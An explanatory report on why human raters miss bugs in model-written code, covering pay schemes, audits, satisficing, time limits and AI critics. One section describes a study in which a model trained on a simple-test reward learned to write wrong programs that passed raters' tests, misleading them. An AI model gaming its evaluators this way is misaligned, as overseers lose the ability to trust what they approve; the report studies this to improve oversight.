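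Piece rates can work well. When Safelite Glass Corporation, an American company that fits car windscreens, switched to them, output per worker rose by 44% and profits rose too. Piece rates should also attract more productive workers, since they gain most from the scheme. Economists have found several workplaces in which measured quality held up under piece rates. But a badly fitted windscreen is likely to leak, and the customer will complain, whereas a rater rarely hears about the bugs she misses. Per-task pay for ratings would also attract people who finish quickly, and a vendor that does few audits can't easily tell whether they are fast because they are good at finding bugs or because they have stopped looking.

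Holmstrom and Milgrom write that "constraints are substitutes for performance incentives". If an employer can't measure the work well enough to reward it, it can pay a flat wage and restrict what else people do on company time, as a vendor does when it combines hourly pay with screen monitoring. A time cap is much cruder because it limits careful checking as well as idle time. Their theory also suggests splitting the job by how easily the employer can measure each part. One person could be paid per task to run tests, and another paid by the hour to look for faults the tests miss.

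The vendor could also audit more. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, point out that a company can't judge a rater by how well the trained model performs, since the training data come from many sources, so it has to check a sample of her answers. They study a contract with a base payment and a bonus if n checked answers pass a statistical test. Raters adjust their effort to the test, so the benefit of checking more answers grows slowly. The company's loss from not seeing the rater's effort shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so going from 25 checked answers to 100 cuts that loss by a little more than half. This rate describes large samples and may be inaccurate for a sample of 25.

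### The same formula for a developer

A developer who reviews code for her own project faces the same choice. In her case, the audit probability a becomes b, the chance that a missed bug comes back to her, and the penalty F becomes L, what it costs her when it does. This example assumes that c is $1 a minute, because her time is probably worth more than the rater's, and that L is $2,000. If b is 0.5, she checks for 60 minutes and finds 95% of the bugs. If b is 0.05, because she is about to change teams or the code is a throwaway script, she checks for 14 minutes and finds half, slightly less than the contracted rater does with a $500 penalty.

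So the model predicts that people check more when a bug is likely to come back to them with serious consequences. Many developers have good reason to expect that it won't, so they aren't always more careful than raters in the model. Developers and raters also respond to a critic in the same way. A critic that finds 60% of bugs reduces the hour of checking to 42 minutes and the 14 minutes to zero.

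Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis of ownership has similar implications. Workers who own an asset take care of it because they keep its future value, and may take too much care unless they are paid well for output. Employees and contractors who look after someone else's asset lack that motive. By this standard, most employed developers are in between, since their employer owns the code but they may have to maintain it.

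### What the model leaves out

Many raters care whether their work is any good. *How Humans Help LLMs* explicitly does not assume that annotators intend to supply bad data, and some of the Mercor workers in the previous section worked unpaid to finish tasks properly. The model can include this by adding a personal cost, in dollars, for every missed bug, whether or not an auditor sees it. A rater with a $100 penalty does no checking, but if she would also pay $60 to avoid passing a bug on to strangers, she checks for 16 minutes. With a critic that finds 60% of bugs, even this rater would do no checking, because she knows that strangers are now less likely to be harmed. If she feels obliged to read every line regardless, the critic won't change her effort.

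The smooth curve for finding bugs is another simplification. Industrial engineers have long used similar models for factory inspectors. *The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* balances the cost of time against the cost of errors for an inspector who searches at random, and *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy* does the same for one who searches in order. In *A test of economic models of stopping policy in visual search*, Drury and Chi (1995) asked ten students to inspect printed circuit boards. The students searched systematically and stopped after one or two complete scans, as the economic model predicted.

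However, when the students looked for a single fault, only its type affected their stopping time, although Drury and Chi also varied the defect rate and the costs. Perhaps the changes were too small to make another scan worthwhile, or people stop when they reach the end. In *Limits to human optimization in inspection performance*, another ten people adjusted their standard for calling something a fault to the costs and probabilities, but often used simpler rules when the task became more complex. These samples are tiny, and inspecting circuit boards is different from judging code. Still, a rater reading a file from top to bottom may well behave more like these inspectors than like the smooth model.

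This changes the effect of a critic. Suppose one complete pass through the file takes 20 minutes, costs the rater $13.33 and finds 80% of the bugs. With a $500 penalty and no critic, the pass saves her $22.40 in expected penalties, so she does it. A critic that finds 60% of the bugs reduces the saving to $8.96, so she skips the pass, and the share of bugs found falls from 80% to 60%. With a $1,000 penalty, she would still do the pass after reading the critique, and together they would find 92%. The critic can make the ratings better or worse, depending on the penalty, which never happens with the smooth curve.

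The model also treats the bugs a critic misses as no harder for a person to find than the ones it catches. That seems optimistic, because people and critics could rely on the same shortcuts. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers who oversee coding agents tend to assume code is correct if it passes its unit tests. A critic that gave too much weight to passing tests would miss many of the same bugs as those developers.

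Suppose 60% of bugs are easy, with k = 0.07, and the rest are hard, with k = 0.02. With a $1,000 penalty, a rater working alone checks for about 25 minutes and finds 66% of all the bugs. If the critic finds exactly the easy ones, looking for the hard ones isn't worth the rater's time. She then misses the hard bugs she would have found while looking for easy ones, and the total drops to 60%.

Finally, some raters lack the knowledge to recognise certain bugs, however long they check. The exponential curve ignores this, because it implies that anyone can find any bug given enough time. Suppose a rater could never recognise half of the bugs. With no critic and a $1,000 penalty, she checks for 15 minutes and finds 26% of all the bugs. If the vendor raises the penalty to $10,000, she checks for an hour and finds 48%, and no penalty could get her past 50%.

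## Are poor ratings of code due to low effort, lack of skill or hard tasks?

The best way to improve ratings of code depends on why they are wrong. If raters could find the bugs but stop looking too early, a bonus or a looser time cap should help. If they wouldn't recognise a bug even after an hour, the money would be better spent on people who know the library or the type of vulnerability. If almost nobody could find the bug by reading, raters probably need better tests or a critic. All three causes produce the same wrong rating, so most evidence for any one of them is indirect.

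### How far raters agree

Laboratories rarely know the right rating for an answer, so they often check whether raters agree. McAleese and colleagues found that OpenAI's contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques of the same program was better overall. The contractors agreed much more about whether a critique mentioned a particular bug that had already been described to them. Their overall preferences were also more consistent when they knew of a bug in the program.

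The contractors came from the same pool in each case, so low effort alone can't explain the low agreement. But a description of the bug gives raters knowledge they may lack and also saves them the trouble of searching, which makes it hard to separate lack of skill from low effort.

Raters can agree fairly often about which of two programs is better. *BigCodeArena* (2025) collected votes from the public on pairs of model-written programs, then asked two developers with more than five years' experience to judge the pairs from 470 conversations again. Both ran the code first. They agreed with the original votes 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, and with each other 83.2% of the time. One expert therefore agreed with the public more often than with the other expert. If every pair had one right answer and the experts made mistakes independently, each would have been right about 91% of the time. But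 many of their disagreements were about programs that both worked and differed in how they handled inputs or error messages, and those pairs may have no right answer.

When a question is purely one of taste, experts can agree barely more than they would by chance. For *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) showed 73 experts pairs of working Python snippets that differed in style, such as the number of comments. Three experts rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer the first) to 5 (strongly prefer the second). Their ratings differed by 1.74 points on average, compared with 1.94 for ratings picked at random. When the snippets differed in the amount of commenting, the average difference was 1.93.

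Those experts didn't need to guess. To join the study, they had to get a perfect score on a test that asked which snippet had more comments, was more modular or took more computation. They could see these differences but disagreed about whether they liked them. Agreement in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 coding data was very high, but Wang and colleagues measured it after filtering the ratings. Neither result is very useful for measuring effort.

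Raters can also agree because they have all missed the same problem. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI took answers that one contractor had rated "flawless" and had a second contractor rate them again without help. Only 6% received a substantially worse rating. In a separate group of "flawless" answers, where a critic claimed to have found a problem and the second contractor could read the claim, 24% did. That group probably contained more real problems, since the critic had flagged every answer in it. Most of the tasks also weren't code. Still, a second rating from the same kind of rater may catch fewer missed problems than a laboratory hopes.

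### The faults that SWE-bench's reviewers missed

An unusually well-documented case of experienced developers overlooking faults comes from OpenAI. SWE-bench is a benchmark of how well models fix real problems in open-source Python projects. A model gets the code and a written description of the problem, and its fix counts as correct if it passes tests hidden from the model. Some descriptions were too vague, and some tests rejected good solutions.

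OpenAI worked with 93 Python developers to remove unfair tasks from SWE-bench (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Each developer first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled by hand, and received detailed feedback during training. Three developers then independently rated each of 1,699 tasks from 0 to 3, where 2 or above meant a serious fault. OpenAI used the most severe of the three labels, so one label of 2 or above was enough to remove a task. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI selected 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified.

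In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on that set. It had audited 138 of the 500 tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team confirmed any fault they reported. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a good solution didn't need. One task's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the task's description didn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. A task from SymPy, a mathematics library, described one bug, but its tests covered the fixes for three.

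The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited. It chose them because its model o3 had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts, and unfair tests are one reason a good model would fail. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, about 16% of the 500 would be flawed. The developers were judging tasks and tests rather than code written by a model, but like the raters, they were reading unfamiliar code and looking for faults that are easy to overlook.

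Even 16% implies that individual developers missed a lot. If every task they removed in 2024 was flawed, along with 16% of those they kept, then about 7% of the flawed tasks got past all three developers. If they made their mistakes independently, each one missed about 41% of the flawed tasks, because 0.41 cubed is roughly 0.07. Only about 0.5% would get past six such people, so the audit could have found many more flaws without anyone working harder or knowing more. Reviewers tend to miss the same flaws, which would make 41% too high, but it would be too low if the developers also removed some sound tasks by mistake.

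Both inattention and lack of knowledge seem plausible here. A developer can notice the `get_annotation` problem just by comparing the names in the test with those in the description. The SymPy problem is harder to notice for someone who doesn't know the library. OpenAI gave the developers time to learn each project but didn't require prior experience with it. OpenAI doesn't report how it paid them. It recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. According to the news site NeuronFeed, it later found serious flaws in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks.

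Reviewers can do better when they have more evidence. For *SWE-Cycle* (2026), three full-time professionals checked an automatic judge's verdicts on 946 pieces of work by coding agents, at about one an hour. They had a correct reference solution and the logs from running the code. A researcher who re-checked 48 cases blind found one mistake, but with a sample that small, the true error rate could be as high as about 11%. These reviewers had good evidence, plenty of time and steady employment, so we can't tell which of these made the difference.

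### Signs of satisficing

The standard theory of low-effort answers comes from survey research. In 1991, the psychologist Jon Krosnick described four steps in answering a question well: understanding it, searching memory, combining what is found into a judgement, and reporting it. People who satisfice do some of these steps carelessly, or skip the search and the judgement and give an answer that looks reasonable. Krosnick argued that people are more likely to satisfice when the task is difficult and when they have less ability or motivation.

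On this account, low effort is partly a result of low skill and hard tasks. A rater who has never used Python's `os.path` module needs longer to check the /safedir function and is less likely to succeed, so she has more reason to give up. If she submits after five minutes, the vendor may conclude that she is lazy, but a short course on file paths might have led her to keep checking.

Krosnick's signs of satisficing include choosing the first acceptable option, agreeing with whatever the question states, giving everything the same rating, answering "don't know" and picking at random. A satisficing code rater might favour whichever program she reads first or mark most pairs as equal.

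Vendors can check for some signs of low effort, such as a habit of favoring the first answer. In the coding ratings that Wang and colleagues published, which run from −3 (first answer much better) to 3 (second answer much better), the average is −0.128, only a slight preference for the first answer. Hedged ratings are harder to interpret, because a rater who keeps choosing "slightly better" could be avoiding the work or following her training. Scale AI's coding raters tended to call one answer "better", while another vendor's raters, who judged answers to multilingual prompts, more often gave balanced or hedged ratings. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained people to use the scale differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier.

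Speed is better evidence of low effort if the ratings are also inaccurate. *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models* (2022) excluded three of the 49 people who judged model-written code (6%). All three were among the fastest tenth of participants and were less accurate than chance. This rule would catch only the most obvious cases, because someone who guessed slowly would stay in the data.

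Chatbots have made low effort harder to detect. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated that 33 to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on keystrokes and a classifier trained to recognise machine-written text. In a later experiment, Veselovsky and other colleagues estimated that around 30% of workers used one when nobody mentioned chatbots. Asking workers not to use them and making copying and pasting harder cut that share by about half.

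These were summaries, which a chatbot can write in seconds. There seems to be no comparable published figure for code raters. Because of this risk, Mokhova and colleagues compared their experts' written explanations with text from popular models. A vendor has much less to examine when a rater chooses between two programs. The rater could paste both into a chatbot and submit its choice, and only her short justification might reveal that she had done so.

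### When raters can't see the difference

Raters who pass the work to a chatbot don't necessarily rate less accurately, because people and models fail on different kinds of code. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) gave 18 developers pairs of programs in which one was known to be more correct, faster or more secure. Three developers judged each pair, and the majority decided. A tie counted as half right. The table separates ties from majority votes for one program.

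| What the developers judged | Score, with ties as half right | Share of ties | Right when they made a choice | Best model's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness | 84.9% | 19% | 93% | 68.9% |
| Efficiency | 74.9% | 11% | 78% | 81.2% |
| Security | 59.7% | 74% | 87% | 99.5% |

The developers did badly on security because they usually saw no difference between the programs. When they did choose one, they were nearly always right. Low effort doesn't fit the other results, even though calling two programs equal is an easy way to avoid work. The same developers called only 11% of the efficiency pairs equal, although doing so would have saved them just as much work. They also spent about nine minutes on each efficiency or security task, compared with 6.8 minutes on each correctness task.

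The security flaws weren't especially obscure either, since one model identified 99.5% of them in 2024. The task may have suited models unusually well, because an automatic analyser had found the flaws and another model had written the repairs. But Liu and colleagues think the developers lacked specialist knowledge, which seems right. A rater who had given all these tasks to the best model available would have been far more accurate on security but considerably less accurate on correctness.

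None of the developers reported low confidence in any of the three categories. Higher pay is therefore unlikely to fix poor ratings, because a developer who believes that two programs are equally secure has no reason to spend another ten minutes on them, even for a large bonus.

### What more money buys

If low effort caused most bad ratings, people should become more accurate when they are paid more for accuracy. The experiments that test this most directly involve no code or AI advice, and several took place on Mechanical Turk, where tasks usually pay cents. They can still show which kinds of mistakes become less common when people are paid more for accuracy.

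In one 2009 experiment, Mason and Watts paid workers between nothing and ten cents a set to put shuffled traffic-camera images in the right order. Workers on higher fees sorted more sets but were no more accurate. Mason and Watts attribute this to anchoring. People who were paid more also thought the work was worth more, so workers at every fee level felt a little underpaid, and those on higher fees were no more motivated than the rest.

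This result fits the model in the previous section, because a higher fee for every finished task doesn't reward accuracy. How workers were paid made more difference than how much. In Mason and Watts's second experiment, workers searched for hidden words in puzzles. Those paid only for completed puzzles did better work, at a lower cost, than those paid for each word. Mason and Watts call the per-puzzle scheme a "quota", but it required workers to finish each puzzle, not to complete a certain number of tasks per hour.

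Paying workers for quality can improve their work. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015) randomly offered some Mechanical Turk workers a bonus for good work. The bonus improved results on some tasks, including proofreading for spelling mistakes the researchers had planted, but made no difference on others. They found that the exact standard for earning the bonus mattered little, but the bonus had to be large enough for workers to notice.

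A task is called *effort-responsive* if people can do it better by trying harder. Proofreading is an example, because nearly everyone who can read will recognise a misspelt word once they look at it properly. Some bugs are also easy to recognise, such as a crash that a rater of any background may see when she tests a function with an empty list. Other bugs look like good code unless she already knows what is wrong with them. A bonus for accuracy should help her find the first kind of bug but do little to help her find the second kind.

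Ho and colleagues also noticed that Mechanical Turk workers believe clients may refuse to pay for very poor work. Ordinary pay therefore already gives them a weak incentive to be accurate, which would make a bonus look less effective than if workers were sure of being paid. Code raters who worry about losing their accounts are probably in a similar position.

In another experiment, John Horton, Daniel Chen and Aaron Shaw compared many incentives by asking Mechanical Turk workers questions with known answers. Workers with no special incentive got an average of 2.08 right. The two best schemes added almost half a correct answer, or a little under 24%, according to Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011). Appeals to social motives had no measurable effect.

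In one of the successful schemes, workers were told they would earn less if their answers disagreed with other people's. In the other, the Bayesian truth serum, workers predict how others will answer and are rewarded for giving answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. Both schemes may get people to read the question properly. For code, though, a penalty for disagreement would fall on the one rater in five who noticed the fault in the /safedir function, and it might discourage her from reporting such faults.

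Horvitz, Schwamb and colleagues compared volunteers with workers on several pay schemes in a difficult astronomy task. They found that volunteers and paid workers could perform comparably if the task was well designed, but that the choice of pay scheme could also make people work faster and lower the quality of their work. A vendor that changes its pay scheme and looks only at the number of finished ratings could easily miss a drop in quality.

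All these sums were small, so perhaps nobody offered enough. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested that possibility in *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?* (2023). They gave more than 1,200 students in Nairobi reasoning problems that people often get wrong, and raised the reward for some of them a hundredfold, to more than a month's income. One type of problem has an intuitive answer that is wrong. Another requires people to combine new evidence with how common something was beforehand, which many fail to do.

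The high stakes made students spend about 40% longer on the problems, so the money did increase effort. Accuracy improved only slightly or not at all. The biggest gains came on problems with a tempting wrong answer, where a person who pauses has a reasonable chance of noticing the mistake. On the other problems, students mostly took longer to reach the same wrong answer.

How much a 40% increase in checking time would help depends on the bug. In the search model from the previous section, suppose a rater who normally checks for 15 minutes checks for 21 instead. If she has a 5% chance per minute of finding a bug she hasn't found yet, the share she finds rises from 53% to 65%. With a 2% chance per minute, it rises from 26% to 34%. If she wouldn't recognise the bug, it stays at zero. A month's income is also far more than any vendor will pay for one rating.

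The `startswith` bug is most like the problems with a tempting wrong answer, because a programmer who stops to think about the line can work out the error. A large bonus might well help raters catch it, but would do less for a rater who doesn't know that symbolic links exist.

### OpenAI's own explanation

McAleese and colleagues read the critiques that contractors had written without help to see why they had missed so many inserted bugs. They give three reasons, in order of importance: the contractors wrote shorter reviews, they sometimes lacked the knowledge a task required, and some of the bugs were hard to spot. This is the researchers' view from reading the critiques, and they attach no percentages to it.

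The brevity of human reviews seems at first to support the effort explanation. In the part of the training data that includes both kinds, human critiques averaged 126 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the models' averaged 310. OpenAI found throughout the project that critiques making more claims were more likely to include the bug, so a contractor who stopped after a few comments might have found it by continuing.

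But reviews can be short for reasons other than low effort. Someone who doesn't know the library has less to write about, so some of what looks like low effort may be lack of skill. Human critiques contained far fewer trivial complaints and invented bugs than the models' did, which suggests that contractors left out things they weren't sure of. OpenAI also told the people comparing critiques to favour concise ones. Contractors made more comments when they had help from a model, but the form they received already contained the model's comments, so the increase doesn't prove that they had been holding back before.

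Contractors typically took 50 minutes per critique, which also suggests that most of them were not careless, unless OpenAI or its vendor paid by the hour. Some may have spent part of that time away from the screen.

The difficulty of the bugs probably deserves more weight than a third-place ranking implies, at least in this experiment. OpenAI had asked the people inserting bugs to check that a critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably subtler, even for the research team. Contractors found them harder to catch than the natural mistakes in ChatGPT's code, but those natural mistakes are an easy sample because they include only ones that other raters had already caught.

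In a smaller experiment, contractors from the same pool had to pick the working solution from pairs of answers to competitive programming problems of varying difficulty, without running the code. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems became harder. Difficulty could explain this drop even if the contractors cared just as much about the hard problems, although by Krosnick's account some of them may also have given up sooner.

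Low effort probably explains the worst raters, such as the three who were very fast and worse than chance, and some of the missed bugs that one more test would have exposed. It is a weak explanation for developers who spend nine minutes on a pair of programs and confidently call them equally secure. The ranking could be right that OpenAI's contractors showed signs of low effort, since their reviews were short, but it doesn't show how many would have found the bug if paid to keep going.

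## What does a time limit do to the judgement of code?

Even a careful, skilled rater can approve a faulty program if her time runs out before she finds the fault. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to judge model-written programs and gave them ten minutes for each. After the researchers trained the model on a stand-in for the programmers' judgement, the programmers approved many more wrong programs, even though they worked at least as hard as before.

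### Ten minutes a program

The programs were answers to puzzles from APPS, a benchmark with an average of 34 tests per puzzle. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its puzzle. Wen and colleagues hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science and electronic engineering, all experienced in Python. After each had judged ten practice programs, the researchers dropped people who were very careless or submitted answers that looked like ChatGPT's, and kept ten for the main experiment. The ten could write their own tests and run the programs, but the interface stopped them from copying the code into a chatbot.

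Their pay depended on whether they were right and how sure they claimed to be.

| Stated confidence | Pay if right | Pay if wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | $9 | $1 |
| 75% | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure (50%) | $2 | $2 |

If a rater's verdict has probability p of being right, she can expect to earn 1 + 8p dollars by claiming certainty and 2 + 2p by claiming 75% confidence. Certainty pays more whenever p is above one in six, so it is always the best choice for the verdict she thinks more likely. A rater who tossed a coin and claimed to be certain would average $5, compared with $2 for admitting she had no idea. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage people from answering "unsure", and warn against reading the stated confidence as a true probability.

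The pay scheme probably raised the number of false approvals, because "unsure" counted as not approving the program. Some raters who had doubts about a wrong program presumably approved it for the money. This would have happened before and after the model's training, but it could have added to the rise in false approvals after training if the later programs left more raters in doubt. Raters didn't always choose the answer that paid most, though. Most of the extra false approvals after training came with 75% confidence, and a rater who really was 75% sure would have earned $3.50 more on average by claiming certainty.

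These raters had a much stronger reason to be careful than most contractors in one respect. The researchers knew the right answer to every task, so they could check every verdict, and a confident mistake cost the rater $8.

### How the wrong programs got through

In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues noticed that people mostly judged programs by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. They didn't have enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated this behaviour by rewarding a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its puzzle, meaning the two that the untrained model's programs passed most often. This reward matched the raters' verdicts nearly as well as the raters matched each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

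| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs that raters approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

The share of programs that raters approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the share that were correct barely changed. Nine of the ten raters made more mistakes after the training. With so few raters, the increase is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

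Before the training, a wrong program typically failed the first test that a rater wrote. Afterwards, wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests a rater wrote. In one pair, the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests and the trained model's passed 26.8%, but only the trained model's program got past the rater. The untrained model had put the main logic in a small function called `check`, where the mistake was easy to see. The trained model had used nested loops and no separate functions, so the rater had to rely on tests.

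The trained model's wrong programs were generally more complex and had fewer helper functions. They also contained fewer of the mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

A rater can't make up for this just by writing more tests of the same kind. If each simple test has a 40% chance of exposing a fault in a wrong program, three independent tests would catch 78% of wrong programs. If training cuts the chance per test to 10%, three tests catch 27%, and six still catch only 47%. The three tests of the /safedir function had the same weakness, since none used a directory with a similar name.

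Wen and colleagues also trained a model to pass all of a puzzle's tests. In a smaller comparison of 160 puzzles, its programs were correct more often than the untrained model's, and false approvals rose much less than under the two-test reward. So the problem seems to come from rewarding programs for passing simple tests, rather than from training with rewards in general.

### Would more time have helped?

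Wen and colleagues gave every rater ten minutes, so their results can't show how many mistakes the limit caused. The average times are high enough to rule out raters having stopped trying. But they were also close to the 600-second limit, with an average of 60 seconds left unused before the training and 42 afterwards. Raters may have wanted much longer for the harder programs, and the recorded times couldn't have shown it.

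With half an hour, they might have found the faults, or they might have written more simple tests. *A controlled experiment on time pressure and confirmation bias* gives some reason to expect more simple tests. Its 42 graduate students designed test cases from a written specification, with either 30 or 60 minutes for a task that took about 45 in a pilot. Overall, they wrote far more tests of behaviour that the specification described than of situations it left out. The 30-minute group didn't favour the described behaviour more than the 60-minute group did.

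Those students never ran their tests, and they weren't judging a finished program. Still, the habit that the trained model's programs exploited may not come from hurrying.

### The dispute over the training

Other researchers who set out to build on this work read the published code and objected to how the team had trained its models. In the programming experiment, the software cut off the end of about a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited the model's answers to 384 tokens. A model trained this way might write programs that are harder to judge, either because it makes them denser to avoid losing the end or because it adds complicated branches to cover whatever the missing text could have asked for.

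The critics had more serious objections to a second experiment, in which people judged answers to questions about long stories. The training software had cut the stories so short that the model usually couldn't have worked out the right answer. The critics reran one version of this experiment with complete stories, a newer model and different prompts. The model's accuracy rose from 36% to 70%, whereas in the original it had become more convincing without becoming more accurate. The critics didn't repeat any of the human judging or rerun the programming experiment with the problems fixed, and they said they would be somewhat surprised if the cut-offs explained most of that experiment's effect.

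The original team replied that it had deliberately built flaws into the rewards to imitate flawed supervision, and had never prompted the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. For programming, the team meant to imitate raters' limited time to write tests. It added that popular training software commonly cuts off long text, although the leading laboratories may have enough computing power to avoid this. The team maintained that the deception was unintended, but accepted that people could disagree about what counts as unintended.

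This dispute matters more for the claim that ordinary training produces misleading programs than for the question of time limits, because people with ten minutes and good reasons to be careful approved nearly half of the wrong programs, however the model came to write them. It is uncertain how often contractors meet programs like these. Judging by the smaller comparison, laboratories that reward models for passing thorough tests should produce fewer of them. The model was also small, with about seven billion parameters, and is now old.

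### Experiments that varied the time

No published experiment seems to have varied the time limit for people judging model-written code without help. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of judgement and from software testing.

Time limits look harmless, or even useful, when people judge whether a document is relevant to a search. Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, tested this with workers on CrowdFlower, a marketplace similar to Mechanical Turk. They found that limits could reduce the cost and that the judgements improved, with the best results at 25 to 30 seconds per document.

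There are two reasons to be careful about applying this to code. First, workers with no limit made about 80% of their judgements in under 35 seconds, so a 30-second limit took little time away from most of them. Second, in the most successful version, workers had to wait until the time was up before they could answer. On a scale where 1 is perfect, American workers' agreement with expert labels was 0.50 with no limit, 0.47 when they had up to 30 seconds, and 0.61 when they had to take exactly 30 seconds. The scores for neighbouring times vary quite a lot, so the exact gap isn't reliable, but part of the benefit may well have come from stopping people from answering too soon, which a vendor's time cap doesn't do.

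*Time-Limits and Summaries for Faster Relevance Assessing* (2019) reports a similar result from 60 participants, who had 15, 30 or 60 seconds to judge either a full document or a short summary. Both the summaries and the time limits, even the 15-second one, made participants faster without a significant loss of quality. Participants most liked having a summary and 60 seconds. The result may not apply to code, because a reader can often tell what an article is about from its first paragraph, but a program can have a bug after many correct lines.

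Finding faults in software seems to suffer more from a lack of time. *More testers* (Mäntylä and Itkonen, 2013) describes an experiment with 130 people on the effects of restricting time and adding people in manual testing. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a review, reports that testers under time pressure found fewer defects each but more per hour. The gain per hour was 71%, although the two groups' conditions also differed in other ways.

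A vendor might therefore prefer several hurried raters to one who takes her time. Whether this works depends on how it combines their answers. In the earlier search model, with a 5% chance per minute, one rater with 30 minutes finds 78% of bugs. Three raters with ten minutes each find 39%, and if they search independently, at least one of them finds the bug 78% of the time. But if the vendor goes by the majority verdict, it catches only 34% of bugs, missing more than half of those that at least one rater found.

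In *Time Pressure*, Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues (2014) asked 54 students to review software requirements for defects while writing test cases. In the hurried condition, they multiplied each student's score by a number that fell by 0.02 for every minute spent, from 1.8 after five minutes to 1 after 45 and 0.2 after 85. A student who had worked for 45 minutes therefore gained from another minute only if it improved her work by about 2%. This is closer to per-task pay than to a time cap, because each extra minute lowers the multiplier but nobody has to stop.

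The students worked considerably more efficiently under this scheme, with no statistically significant loss in the number of defects they found (p = 0.342). The 2019 review describes the result as a reduction in effectiveness, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment might also have been too small to detect a modest loss. Mäntylä and colleagues recommend moderate pressure only for limited periods and for well-structured, straightforward tasks. The points at stake were only 3.6% of the course total, so a rater who could lose her income might react differently.

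Their reason for rejecting a fixed limit applies directly to contractors. People work at different speeds, so a limit that the fastest barely notice may make the slowest give up. A vendor that sets its limit by the average time would probably get hasty ratings from its slower raters, including some who are slow because they check more.

### Which code needs more time

A time limit probably harms judgements of complicated code more than judgements of simple code, but there is little direct evidence. *Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions* (2017), which analysed 1,270 papers, lists the idea that pressure causes more errors in complex tasks than in simple ones as a hypothesis to test. In an experiment reused by *Identifying Effective Program Comprehension Strategies through Gaze Transitions over Syntactic Elements* (2026), participants had two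 and a half minutes to read a Java program and answer a question about it, such as the value of a variable at a certain point. A pilot had shown that this was generally enough time for easy programs but too little for difficult ones. The participants only had to understand the code, while a rater has to understand it and then judge it.

Reading time matters much more under a short cap. Suppose a rater must understand a program before she can look for bugs, and then has a 5% chance per minute of finding each one. With a ten-minute cap, she finds 33% of bugs if understanding takes two minutes and 10% if it takes eight. With a 30-minute cap, the figures are 75% and 67%, so she finds only slightly fewer bugs in the harder program.

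A short time limit should therefore do more harm when something about the code delays understanding, such as its size. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites earlier research in which reviewers were worse at detecting defects in large changes, and it also names time pressure as a barrier to effective review. Tangled structure also delays understanding, as the trained model's nested loops showed, and missing documentation may too. In one experiment described in the 2019 review, time pressure made no difference when people maintained documented programs, but under pressure they spent 20% less time on undocumented ones, so they seem to have cut back where the code probably needed the most study.

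The effect of a time limit also depends on the type of fault. The table is for a rater who already understands the program, and it varies only her chance of finding the fault in each additional minute.

| Chance of finding the fault per minute | Found in 10 minutes | Found in 30 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 26%, such as a crash on ordinary input | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| About 5%, such as a wrong result on an unusual input | 39% | 78% |
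| About 0.2%, such as a flaw in a library she doesn't know | 2% | 6% |

A ten-minute cap most reduces detection of the middle kind of fault, which a rater can recognise but has to search for. Hurry may also make people look in the wrong place. The 2019 review describes another experiment, on buying software, in which people under time pressure concentrated on higher-level matters, while those with more time looked harder at the details. A hurried rater who did the same would still notice that a program solved the wrong problem, but might miss a comparison that should have been "less than or equal to".

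The /safedir function is so short that ten minutes should be plenty, and another 20 might not help a rater who misses its fault. The security fix in MLflow that Anthropic's raters judged could take longer. A rater new to the project could easily spend ten minutes finding out which other parts of it call the changed code, so with a ten-minute cap she would have to give her verdict before she had started looking for bugs.

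## What happened when contractors were given a critic?

A critic can point a rater to a suspicious line before she has understood the rest of the program, so it could partly make up for a time limit. It could also give her a reason to stop reading. The main evidence from paid code raters is OpenAI's 2024 work on CriticGPT, a GPT-4-generation critic that reviewed short answers, mostly in Python, and couldn't look through a whole repository.

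### Comments already on the form

The contractors who wrote critiques for McAleese and colleagues started with either an empty form or one that already contained CriticGPT's comments, usually about four per program. They typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique.

Contractors commonly removed comments from the critic's list, which someone who only wanted to finish would not have done. They also commonly kept comments unchanged, and less often reworded a comment or added one of their own.

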